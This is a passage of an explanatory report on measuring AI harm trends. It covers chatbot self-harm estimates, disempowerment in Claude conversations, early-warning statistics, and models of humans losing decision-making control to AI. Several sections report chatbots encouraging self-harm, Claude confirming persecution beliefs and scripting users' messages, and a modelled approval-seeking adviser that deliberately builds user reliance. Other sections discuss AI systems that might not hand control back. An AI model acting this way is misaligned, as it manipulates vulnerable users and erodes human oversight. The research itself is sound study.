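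So an evaluator who knows that bad cases have become more or less common still cannot predict which way the reviewers' standards have moved. Replacing the reviewers with software does not help much. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on examples from two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. When they tested it on similarly unbalanced examples, it recognised practically all of the common category but only 61% of the rare one. A network this small is a poor guide to how a modern language model would behave, but it shows that an automated classifier can drift too, in this case in the opposite direction to the people Levari and colleagues studied.

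A change in standards can affect data that look objective. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found a small effect like Levari's, in which people counted milder symptoms as mental illness once clear ones had become rarer. People with a wider concept of illness may be more likely to seek help, so clinics could record more patients even if nobody's health had changed.

### How the display changes the judgement

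Observers may also react to how an evaluator presents a trend. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, ran experiments with 799 people. Some saw a town's winter temperatures over the years as a continuous, noisy line, while others saw only whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. Both displays reflected the same warming, but people who saw the lake data thought climate change had a greater impact. The difference was about 0.4 of a standard deviation, modest but useful to anyone who wants the public to notice a slow change.

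Follow-up experiments suggested that this was because people perceived a sudden shift in the lake data when years marked "frozen" gave way to years marked "not frozen", although the underlying temperature had risen steadily. A yes-or-no indicator therefore makes people less likely to ignore the trend, but an evaluator looking for a critical threshold might mistake the apparent jump for one. Showing the temperatures beside the lake record would reduce this risk.

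### Fixing the definitions in advance

Standards have less room to drift if researchers write down what counts as a case, and which earlier state to compare it with, before collecting the data. Some drift is still possible because reviewers have to decide whether borderline cases meet the definition. The standards of the students who watched the dots drifted even when Levari and colleagues paid them to be consistent.

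An evaluator can measure the remaining drift in standards by asking reviewers to judge old cases again. Suppose that reviewers classed 20% of complaint letters as serious in 2024 and 30% in 2026. The evaluator mixes some of the 2024 letters, without their dates, into the new pile. If the reviewers now class 30% of the old letters as serious, their standards probably account for the whole rise. If they still class 20% as serious, the new letters are worse. Such a test would bear directly on Little and Meng's dispute with V-Dem about whether experts have become harsher judges of democracy. It would be difficult to run, however, because an expert on Hungary would recognise the country even with its name removed.

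Fixed definitions can miss new kinds of harm when the world changes. An evaluator who defined an AI harm in 2024 as something a chatbot types to a user would miss harms from AI systems that speak, or that send emails and spend money on a user's behalf. A definition may also be too narrow from the start. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether the widening of concepts such as abuse and bullying is good or bad, but some of it reflects a better understanding of harm. For example, an evaluator who kept to the criminal law of England and Wales as it stood in 2010 would have found no specific offence of coercive control.

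The evaluator can still change a definition, provided that reviewers apply both the old and new versions for a while. Suppose they find 400 cases in 2025 under the old definition and 600 under the new one, then 660 in 2026 under the new one. Under the new definition, cases rose by 10%. Comparing 660 with 400 would give a rise of 65%, most of it due to the change of definition.

The right baseline also depends on the question. Measuring how much a climate has changed requires a fixed period from before most of the warming. But an engineer sizing a storm drain should use recent rainfall and forecasts, because the drain only has to handle present and future rain.

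### Three things that raise a count

Steady standards would still leave the evaluator with a problem, because most harms never enter any record. The number of recorded incidents is a product of three quantities:

*recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded*

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could occur. Suppose people have a million conversations with a chatbot in one year, one in 1,000 is harmful, and journalists or regulators hear about 5% of the harmful ones. They record 50 incidents. The next year there are three million conversations, one in 2,000 is harmful, and they hear about 10% of the harmful ones. They record 150 incidents that year, three times as many. But the number of harmful conversations has risen by only half, from 1,000 to 1,500, and each conversation is half as likely to be harmful.

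Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a way to separate these quantities. They borrow from epidemiology, where researchers have long had to estimate how dangerous a disease is without knowing exactly how many people have been exposed to it. They use two databases built from news reports, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to find examples of harm and set a lower limit on how much has occurred. Such databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harms that are chronic or spread thinly over many people, so they are weakest on harm that accumulates gradually.

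A database that misses the same share of harms every year can still show whether harm is growing. If it records 1% of harms in each of two years, both totals are a hundred times too small, but the ratio between them is right. If it records 1% in one year and 2% in the next, perhaps because a lawsuit drew journalists' attention, harm will appear to double even if the actual amount hasn't changed. New laws requiring companies to report incidents could have the same effect at first.

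### The monitoring question

Before estimating anything, Mengesha and colleagues write a question with four components: a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (the harm to count) and a timeframe. It takes the form "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?" A fraud researcher might ask how many adults send money in a given year after receiving a call that imitates a relative's voice. Another could ask how many of these calls succeed. Both questions are reasonable, but they have different denominators and could give different trends.

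The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources into an estimate and uses the incident databases only as a lower limit, since the true number can't be smaller than the number recorded. If the data don't support such an estimate, experts give a plausible range. If that range spans more than two orders of magnitude, say from 500 to 100,000 cases, or if the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains.

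Mengesha and colleagues treat a decision not to classify a trend as a finding. It lets regulators know that nobody can say whether a harm is growing or shrinking, and it keeps people from mistaking missing data for an absence of harm. They could not classify the trend in two of their other cases, cyberattacks and deepfake scams. Attackers do not announce how often they try, and failed attempts usually go unreported, so exposure is almost impossible to measure. They could classify the trend for fraud with cloned voices, but only by using what they call a rather weak denominator, the whole population at risk instead of the people whom criminals targeted.

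Where the evidence allows, the analyst places the harm in one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue the present strategy |

Concentration, in which fewer people use a product but a larger proportion of them are harmed, is perhaps the least familiar pattern. For example, a gambling app might lose most of its casual users and keep those who are addicted.

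The labels do not show how much harm there is. Total harm must be growing in an escalating trajectory and shrinking in a receding one. In the other two, one factor rises while the other falls, so the label alone does not show whether total harm is growing or shrinking. Mengesha and colleagues therefore advise readers to consider a label only together with the estimates behind it. A receding harm may still be a heavy burden, and a large concentrating harm may deserve attention sooner than a small escalating one.

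### Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 to 2025

Mengesha and colleagues' main case is conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They define the risk event as a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and they compare 2024 with 2025.

The incident databases alone would have been nearly useless here. A language model that searched the AI Incident Database found two matching reports in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The 2024 reports each described one suicide, while the 2025 reports contained between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, almost all from two reports that covered many people or chatbots at once. The OECD monitor had eight matching reports in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained from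 2024 and three from 2025. Depending on the source and the method, recorded harm had tripled, risen nearly tenfold or grown by a factor of thousands.

Mengesha and colleagues based their main estimates on ChatGPT's weekly users, who rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They counted 18% of these users as American and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the figure up to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly users in the United States at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to the whole period and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

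OpenAI had also published scores for how well its models responded in such conversations. Mengesha and colleagues inferred from these scores that ChatGPT's default model responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% of the time in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
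| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm per exposure fell to about 0.56 of its former level (1.7 divided by 3, though the paper prints the fraction upside down). Because exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, the trajectory is mitigating.

To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues then assumed that the true harm figures were probably within a factor of 2 of their estimates, and the true exposure figures within a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values from these ranges and classified each result. "Mitigating" was the most likely classification but far from certain, with 58.6% of draws, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

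On the central estimates, chatbots responded harmfully in 1.6 million more conversations in 2025 than in 2024, even though the rate of harmful responses fell. A developer checking whether a safeguard works needs the rate, while a health service that has to help the people affected needs the total. Both figures measure bad responses, most of which may not have led to death or injury. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full analysis would subtract any harm that chatbots prevent, for instance when someone who would otherwise have told nobody receives good advice.

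### What the estimate borrows from one company

Almost everything specific to self-harm in this estimate comes from OpenAI, and it requires several assumptions:

- **The 0.15% figure holds for every week of both years.** OpenAI published it only in October 2025. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots during the two years, exposure grew by more than a factor of three.
- **It holds for other chatbots.** OpenAI's share of web traffic fell from about 75% to 60%, so more of the 2025 estimate rests on companies that had published nothing comparable. Character-based chatbots are especially popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases.
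- **The failure rates hold for ordinary conversations.** OpenAI scored its models on conversations it described as challenging, so the rates may be too high for typical ones. It also gave no scores for the models that came before GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024.
- **Other companies' chatbots improved as fast as ChatGPT.** If they had 35% of use in 2025 and went on failing 60% of the time, there would have been about 5.1 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million, and harm per exposure would have fallen to 0.71 of its former level instead of 0.56.
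- **One user with such a conversation in a week counts as one conversation.** Some users will have had several, and a conversation that continued for more than a week may count twice.

In the last calculation, the rate falls even on a pessimistic assumption about other companies. An error in the number of users would also have little effect on the rate. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harmful conversations by multiplying exposure by a failure rate, so an overestimate of users would inflate both harm and exposure and largely cancel out. Their random draws treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, which probably makes the rate look less certain than this kind of error warrants. The failure rates are the weak point, because the whole improvement comes from them and OpenAI measured them itself.

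The annual totals also hide a rise and fall in the weekly number of harmful conversations. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 a week in January 2024 (34 million users × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). In between, the weekly number rose with the number of users until July 2025, then dropped sharply when OpenAI changed its models. An evaluator at the end of 2025 could therefore have said that realised harm was greater than in the year before, and that prospective harm was lower than in the summer if the new failure rates were right and lasted. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

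### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

A falling rate of harm per use is less reassuring when growing use is part of the harm. If people consult a chatbot about more and more of their personal decisions, its advice may improve every year while they become less able to decide without it. Measuring this loss of autonomy requires some way to recognise it in a conversation.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Who's in Charge?* with 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. An automated tool classified and summarised the conversations without researchers reading them. They define people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, if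 someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her into caring more about jobs than she really does, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

A transcript seldom shows what a user believes or does afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, but they count vulnerability as something that makes disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself. The potential for disempowerment was concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate beliefs about persecution. In others,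 it wrote romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending each message. There was also some evidence of actual harm. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it because the words had not felt like their own.

These rates are low, but they describe single conversations. Sharma and colleagues could not follow a person across conversations because of privacy rules, and they acknowledge that small distortions can compound over time. Their definition of disempowerment also excludes losing a skill unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. The study would therefore miss much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, such as a gradual loss of economic bargaining power among people whose conversations with AI are all healthy.

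Sharma and colleagues measured the trend in a different dataset, conversations on which users had submitted feedback between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to those models, and mention that different kinds of users may have begun to give feedback or that users may have come to trust AI more.

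This trend cannot support a claim about all use of Claude, because users choose which conversations to rate. Suppose that 1% of all conversations have disempowerment potential in both years. In the first year, users rate 4% of those conversations and 2% of the rest, so about 2% of rated conversations have disempowerment potential. If users rate 8% of those conversations in the second year and still 2% of the rest, the share rises to about 4%, even though neither Claude's behavior nor what people ask of it has changed.

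Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether this happened. Sharma and colleagues report that, among rated conversations, those with disempowerment potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than the rest. This shows that satisfaction is a bad indicator of this harm, because a company that watched only its approval ratings could see them improve as its users handed over more of their judgement. It does not prove that users were more likely to rate these conversations.

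Anthropic could test the trend by drawing a random sample of all conversations every quarter and classifying each sample with the same version of one tool. It would also need to record each conversation's topic. If relationship advice made up a growing share of use, the overall rate would rise even if Claude responded to every kind of request as before, and this would need a different remedy from a model that had become worse.

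## Can measurements warn that a point of no return is near?

A benefits office could wrongly refuse fewer people every year, right up to the point where it can no longer regain the ability to decide claims without its AI system. An evaluator who wants warning of that point therefore has to measure something other than errors. Ecologists and climate scientists look for statistical signs that a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances. Two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have instead defined an end state for the loss of human control and proposed ways to measure how far away it is.

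### Slower recovery before a collapse

A healthy lake clears after a storm stirs up its mud. If fertiliser slowly builds up in the water, the plants that help the lake clear may die back, so each storm leaves it cloudy for longer. Eventually the lake may turn cloudy and stay that way, because it no longer has a stable clear state. Mathematicians call such a change, in which a stable state disappears or stops being stable, a bifurcation, and scientists often call the threshold a tipping point. The increasingly slow recovery beforehand is called critical slowing down.

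It should be visible even in ordinary fluctuations. Let *x*(*t*) be the distance of a system from its usual state in week *t*. A fraction *a* of that distance remains a week later, and a new random shock arrives:

*x*(*t*+1) = *a x*(*t*) + noise

If *a* is 0.5, half of a disturbance disappears within a week. If *a* is 0.9, this takes nearly seven weeks. Suppose the shocks are independent and have variance σ² (a measure of how widely they vary). The variance *V* of *x* must then satisfy *V* = *a*²*V* + σ², because each week's value combines a shrunken copy of the last one with a fresh shock. It follows that

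*V* = σ²/(1 − *a*²)

At *a* = 0.5 the variance is 1.33σ², and at *a* = 0.9 it is 5.26σ². The shocks are no larger, but the variance is almost four times as great because old disturbances are still fading when new ones arrive. The correlation between one week's value and the next, known as the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals *a*, so it rises too.

*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why *a* should approach 1 before a bifurcation. After a small disturbance, a system returns to its usual state at a rate λ, which is negative, and *a* = e^λ. As the state loses its stability, λ rises to zero, so *a* rises to 1. An observer can therefore look for the signs without knowing how the system works. Fang and colleagues describe a study that found both signs in North Atlantic sea-surface records from 1900 to 2020, which may mean the ocean circulation there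 is nearing collapse.

### When the signs should appear

The method has four main requirements. First, the pressure on the system has to change slowly compared with how fast the system recovers. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that survive a slow change in conditions but collapse when the same change happens quickly.

Second, the collapse has to come from a bifurcation. A single large shock, such as the asteroid that struck the Earth about 65 million years ago, can push a system out of a state that was still stable without recovery slowing first. So can a run of random fluctuations.

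Observers also need enough data to distinguish a trend from chance, and must measure a variable that reflects the weakening part of the system. Even then, they can be misled. Hastings and colleagues point out that variance and autocorrelation can both rise in a system with no tipping point, merely because the shocks have become more correlated.

A real trend toward instability may also stop before the system reaches the threshold. In one simulation in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025), the pressure on a system rose almost to the threshold and then fell back. The system had become less stable, but a forecast that extended the trend wrongly predicted collapse.

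### Ten beehives

Honey bees provide a practical test because colonies infested with *Varroa* mites can collapse within one or two years, and sensors can record hive temperature without disturbing the bees. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) asked in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* whether a failing colony should show critical slowing down, whether anyone could detect it, and whether it would distinguish colonies that collapse from those that survive.

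One study used mathematical models of a bee colony in which the death rate of foraging bees slowly rises. The colony shrinks until, at a critical death rate, it can no longer sustain itself. This is a bifurcation, so the colony should recover more slowly from disturbances as it nears that rate. The study added random disturbances to the models and tested the simulated records for signs of this slowing. In a 10,000-day record, the signs became statistically significant after about 1,600 days, or more than four years. In a one-year record, no lasting signal reached significance at any sampling frequency.

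The real data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five had heavy infestations and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature every 20 minutes. Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator by how well its trend separated the two groups. They used the area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

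| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, but similar trends occurred in the healthy ones. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better guide, but still of limited use. Proverbio and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that best balanced missed collapses against false alarms. With 20-minute readings, the alarm eventually went off in all ten hives. With daily averages, it went off in all five healthy hives and missed two of the five that collapsed.

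Ten hives are too few for a precise estimate of accuracy, but the study suggests several reasons for the poor results. Hive temperature sometimes stayed steady while the number of bees fell, so it was an unreliable measure of colony strength. The random fluctuations were strongly correlated over time, whereas the simple equation assumes independent shocks. Mite infestations or food shortages may also raise the death rate too quickly to meet the condition that pressure increases slowly.

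### Signals hidden by other fluctuations

Choosing the wrong variable may delay a warning until it is nearly useless. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) analyses an observer who measures a mixture of two quantities. One is approaching a tipping point, and the other is unrelated and fluctuates steadily. The variance of the mixture is the sum of a part that grows in proportion to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the remaining distance to the threshold, and a part that stays constant.

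Suppose an observer raises an alarm once the total variance has risen by 50%, the level Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use in an illustration. Their formula gives the share of the distance to the tipping point that the system has covered by then.

| Variance of the unrelated part, compared with the other part at the start | Distance already covered at the alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Equal | 75% |
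| Ten times as large | 98% |

In the last case, almost no lead time (the interval between a warning and the event it warns of) is left. An observer who mistakes the mixture for the quantity that matters will also think the threshold is further away than it is. National unemployment, for example, depends on interest rates, trade and energy prices as well as automation, so ordinary economic fluctuations could hide a loss of resilience in the labour market.

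Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also analyse a system with inertia, like a heavy ball rolling in a valley. As the valley becomes shallower, the variance of the ball's position grows without limit, but the variance of its speed doesn't change, so measuring only the speed would give no warning. They conclude that a lack of detectable signs doesn't rule out an approaching collapse.

### Collapses that follow other collapses

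Ashwin and colleagues studied cascades in which the collapse of a slow "upstream" system can cause the collapse of a faster "downstream" one. They give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, whose meltwater could disrupt the Atlantic circulation. Most of the meltwater would arrive while the ice sheet was collapsing, so the ocean might show little sign beforehand that its circulation was about to be disrupted.

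The study ran 1,000 simulations of each situation and compared runs that tipped within a given period with runs that did not. When pressure on a single system rose steadily, forecasts were good shortly before the tipping point, but accuracy fell quickly for longer forecast periods. When the upstream system affected the downstream one only while collapsing, forecasts for the downstream system were no better than random until that collapse was under way. The longest possible warning was therefore about as long as the upstream collapse, even if the original pressure had been building for much longer. Forecasts remained somewhat better than random when the upstream system put pressure on the downstream one throughout, in proportion to its own state.

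Watching the upstream system isn't always enough either. Hastings and colleagues describe cases in which a change in conditions acts on one system but only the next one in the chain tips, so measurements of the first would give no warning. This is a serious problem for monitoring the kind of accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes. Stable political indicators would offer little reassurance if politics were likely to change only after the economy had begun to fail.

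### Warnings that come too late

Researchers can also overrate an alarm if their scoring ignores when it goes off. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied language models that sometimes get stuck repeating the same text until they reach their length limit. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to raise an alarm before the repetition began. In one model, the classifiers had an AUC above 0.96 at every layer, but the classifier at the best layer flagged seven times as large a share of the text just before the loop as the one at the worst. A rule that raised an alarm only when a response hit the length limit also scored almost perfectly, although by then it was too late to prevent the repetition.

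De Negri and colleagues therefore first fix an acceptable rate of false alarms, then measure how early the alarms come. The same approach would suit slower harms. Proverbio and colleagues could not measure this in their bee study because they did not know exactly when each colony died. Some of their alarms came weeks before a marked change in temperature, and the researchers suggest that even an unreliable alarm a month in advance could be useful to a beekeeper, though a month would be much less useful to a benefits office that needed two years to train new caseworkers.

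A tipping point and a point of no return may also come at different times. Hastings and colleagues explain that a system can cross a threshold and still recover if people reverse the pressure quickly enough, because some systems, possibly including coral reefs, take a long time to move to their new state. People have also restored kelp forests after sea urchins stripped them, by removing the urchins and protecting their predators. Even a perfect warning of a tipping point would therefore not show how long people had left to act, because that also depends on how fast the system changes and what people can do.

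### Could these methods work for a whole society?

Hastings and colleagues do mention a social example, the Arab Spring protests of 2010 and 2011, but they use it to illustrate a cascade, not a successful early warning. They describe a system of 12 countries in which protests spread from one country to others, sometimes skipping those in between. They also mention that rising food prices across the region may have set off some of the protests. The sequence of protests could therefore reflect countries influencing one another, a shared cause, or both.

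A society under pressure from AI would probably fail to meet several of the conditions. Schools, courts and professions can take years to adapt, while companies may introduce a new AI system within months. The data are also sparse. For the simple equation above, the standard error of an estimate of *a* is about √((1 − *a*²)/*n*), where *n* is the number of observations. If the true value is 0.5 and an evaluator has 25 yearly figures, the estimate could easily fall between 0.16 and 0.84. The evaluator would struggle to tell quick recovery from dangerously slow recovery, and would need 50 years of data to compare two such periods.

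There may also be no bifurcation to detect. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe might continue without any abrupt change, in which case people would lose their influence without any critical slowing down. Rising variance in social data would be a reason to investigate, but there is not yet good evidence that it could warn of a permanent loss of human control.

The time a system takes to recover may be a more useful measure than the statistics. Ashwin and colleagues regard recovery time as more fundamental than autocorrelation, which depends on the time between measurements. An evaluator can sometimes observe recovery directly, for instance by recording how long a hospital takes to return to normal after each computer failure.

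### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, rather than fluctuations. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a decision by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end this power. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

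A hypothetical council of five people decides by majority vote. Any three members can carry a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. AI systems then replace the members one at a time.

| Members replaced by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

After two replacements, people still hold three of the five seats, a majority, but they can pass something without AI support only if all three agree. The first replacement makes the largest difference because it removes six of the ten all-human coalitions of three, though people still hold four seats.

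Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If two members of a five-person council left and nobody replaced them, two people could decide instead of three. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. If the council kept all five people and added two AI members, a majority would need four votes. Only five of the 35 groups of four that could form one would be all human, although nobody had lost a seat. In AI agenda control, AI systems influence which options people get to consider.

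The terminal state in the model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux propose it as a target for monitoring how far a society is from irreversibility. But the number of coalitions alone doesn't show whether people have lost control. A council of five people that acted only unanimously would also have one minimal coalition, consisting of all five. The council with three AI members still has ten minimal coalitions, but the AI members could win every vote if they always agreed. An evaluator therefore also needs to know who belongs to the coalitions and whether the members vote independently.

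Independence matters even with fewer AI members. Suppose that two of the five seats belong to copies of the same AI model, which always vote together, and that the three people vote independently, each equally likely to vote yes or no. The AI pair loses only if all three people vote against it, so it is on the winning side 88% of the time. If all five members voted independently, each would be on the winning side 69% of the time.

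The count also doesn't establish that a loss is permanent. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to regain control: the AI systems in charge would have to give it back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be complex and expensive. An evaluator would have to investigate each reason separately.

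### Influence without a vote

Suppose the original council still has five human members, but an AI system reads 200 proposals and forwards only three to them. All ten minimal coalitions are human, yet the council can't choose any of the other 197 proposals. Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of the three routes because people may never learn about the options an AI system excluded.

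An adviser can also gain influence without removing any options. If all five council members receive the same recommendation, and each follows it half the time and otherwise votes at random, the council's majority decision will match the recommendation about 90% of the time. A count of seats or votes would not show this influence.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how this sort of reliance could grow. He uses ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and assumes that it changes as follows:

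ε(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)ε(*t*) + η(1 − ε(*t*))

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the adviser's messages build it. If δ is 0.02 and η is 0.10, someone who begins with no reliance will follow the advice about 60% of the time after ten rounds, and this rate will eventually level off at about 83%. Oberman gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone.

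Oberman then asks when an AI adviser rewarded for approval would do best by building up a person's reliance on it. Building reliance lowers the adviser's rewards at first, and the adviser gains overall only if the relationship lasts long enough. In his worked example, the adviser's best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. Testing an adviser only in short sessions could therefore miss that it would build reliance in longer ones. Oberman proves that a fixed cap on influence limits how much control a person can lose. He also proves that clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, but neither measure makes up for what the person has already lost.

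These results apply to a simplified model, and Oberman did not test them on people. The model omits people who use advice to make a better plan of their own. It also omits the loss of unassisted skill, which could make the harm much harder to reverse.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI systems handle. These trends would capture some of the influence that formal votes leave out. They need interpretation, since people may override a system less often because it has improved. Planting errors among its recommendations, as with the wrongful refusals in the two benefits offices, would help distinguish justified trust from inattention.

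### A simulation of the time remaining

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* gives a timeline in years for the loss of control. Its author, Subramanyam Sahoo, imagines governments after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Highly visible crises repeatedly draw staff and money away from long-term work, adding to the loss of expertise caused by bypassing human judgement. Eventually human capacity to make and contest decisions falls below a critical threshold. Rebuilding that capacity would then mean taking resources from urgent crises and from AI systems that seem to do the job better, so institutions have little incentive to try.

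In the simulations, human capacity reaches the threshold in 15 to 20 years if governments take no countermeasures. With procedures for challenging decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems, reaching the threshold takes 25 to 35 years. Sahoo concludes that these standard remedies delay the outcome but do not prevent it.

To produce such a result, a modeller has to assume the starting capacity, how quickly it declines, how strongly the different pressures reinforce one another and where the threshold lies. The main text gives the years but not the assumed values or any evidence for them. No country has yet governed itself through AGI for decades, so there is no direct experience from which to estimate these values.

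A much simpler calculation than Sahoo's shows how much the estimated number of years can depend on such assumptions. Suppose that capacity starts at 100, falls by 5% a year and cannot recover once it drops below 40. It will reach that threshold in about 18 years. If a remedy slows the decline to 3% a year, it will take about 30 years. But if the decline stays at 5% and the threshold is 20 instead of 40, it will take about 31 years without any remedy.

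Whether a remedy can only delay the outcome also depends partly on what the model assumes. If capacity falls by 5% a year but training adds three points every year, capacity will settle at 60 and never reach the threshold of 40. The years Sahoo gives therefore follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts of when people will lose control. The simulation is more useful for deciding what evidence to collect, such as how quickly officials lose skills they no longer use and whether training can restore them.

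### Trying to do without AI

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary people, knowledge and institutions. RAND is also developing "agency audits" of how new AI models might affect human decisions. One direct test is for an organisation to stop using AI for a particular task and see whether its staff can do it.

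A benefits office could switch off its AI system for a week every year and record how long caseworkers take to resume making decisions, how many claims they complete and how many mistakes they make. Suppose that in the first year they resume within a day and handle 80% of the usual number of claims, but two years later they need four days and handle 45%. Managers could see that the office had become slower to recover without estimating an autocorrelation or assuming that a bifurcation lies ahead.

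A week of delays could harm people who need their benefits, so the office might instead ask caseworkers to decide a random sample of claims by hand while the AI system handles the rest. This would test their skill and let the office compare error rates. It would not show whether they could manage the full workload, or whether other parts of the office would stop working without the system. A full shutdown would also test those things, and would preferably come at short notice so that managers could not prepare for it.

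The results can also give a warning early enough to act on. Suppose the office has 40 caseworkers who can decide claims by hand, loses eight of them a year and needs at least 16 to run without AI. It will reach that minimum in three years. If training replacements takes two years, the office has to begin within one year, while it still has at least 32 experienced caseworkers, rather than wait until only 16 remain.

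Tests of single organisations can still give too favourable a picture of a whole society. One office may be able to hire retired caseworkers, but there may not be enough for every office at once. A company may be able to return to human work but refuse because its competitors would then undercut it. And a planned shutdown has the agreement of whoever controls the system, so it can't show whether people could switch the system off without that agreement.

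## When does an intermediate finding justify action?

If caseworkers now need four days to take over from an AI system, up from one, their managers have a warning. The warning may be wrong, and training more staff costs money. Whether the managers should act depends on how often such warnings prove correct, how much harm a response could still prevent and what the response would cost.

### Most alarms about rare disasters are false

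In a hypothetical set of 1,000 processes, 20 would end in catastrophe if nobody intervened. An alarm catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would end in catastrophe | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Would not | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are true. Harmless processes are so common that a 10% error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. The base rate, which is the share of all processes that would end in catastrophe, is 2% here. If it were 20%, two in three alarms would be true with the same error rates.

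An alarm that is usually false still carries information. It raises the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 14%, and its absence lowers the probability to about 0.5%. But this calculation needs a base rate, and there is none for a permanent loss of human control to AI. If the true rate were 0.2% instead of 2%, the same alarm would be right less than 2% of the time.

### When a doubtful alarm justifies a response

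Let *p* be the probability of the loss, *L* its size, *s* the share of it that a response would prevent and *C* the cost of the response. If nobody acts, the expected loss is *pL*. If people act, they pay *C* and still expect to lose *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. Acting is therefore better on average when

*p* × *sL* > *C*

that is, when the probability multiplied by the preventable loss exceeds the cost.

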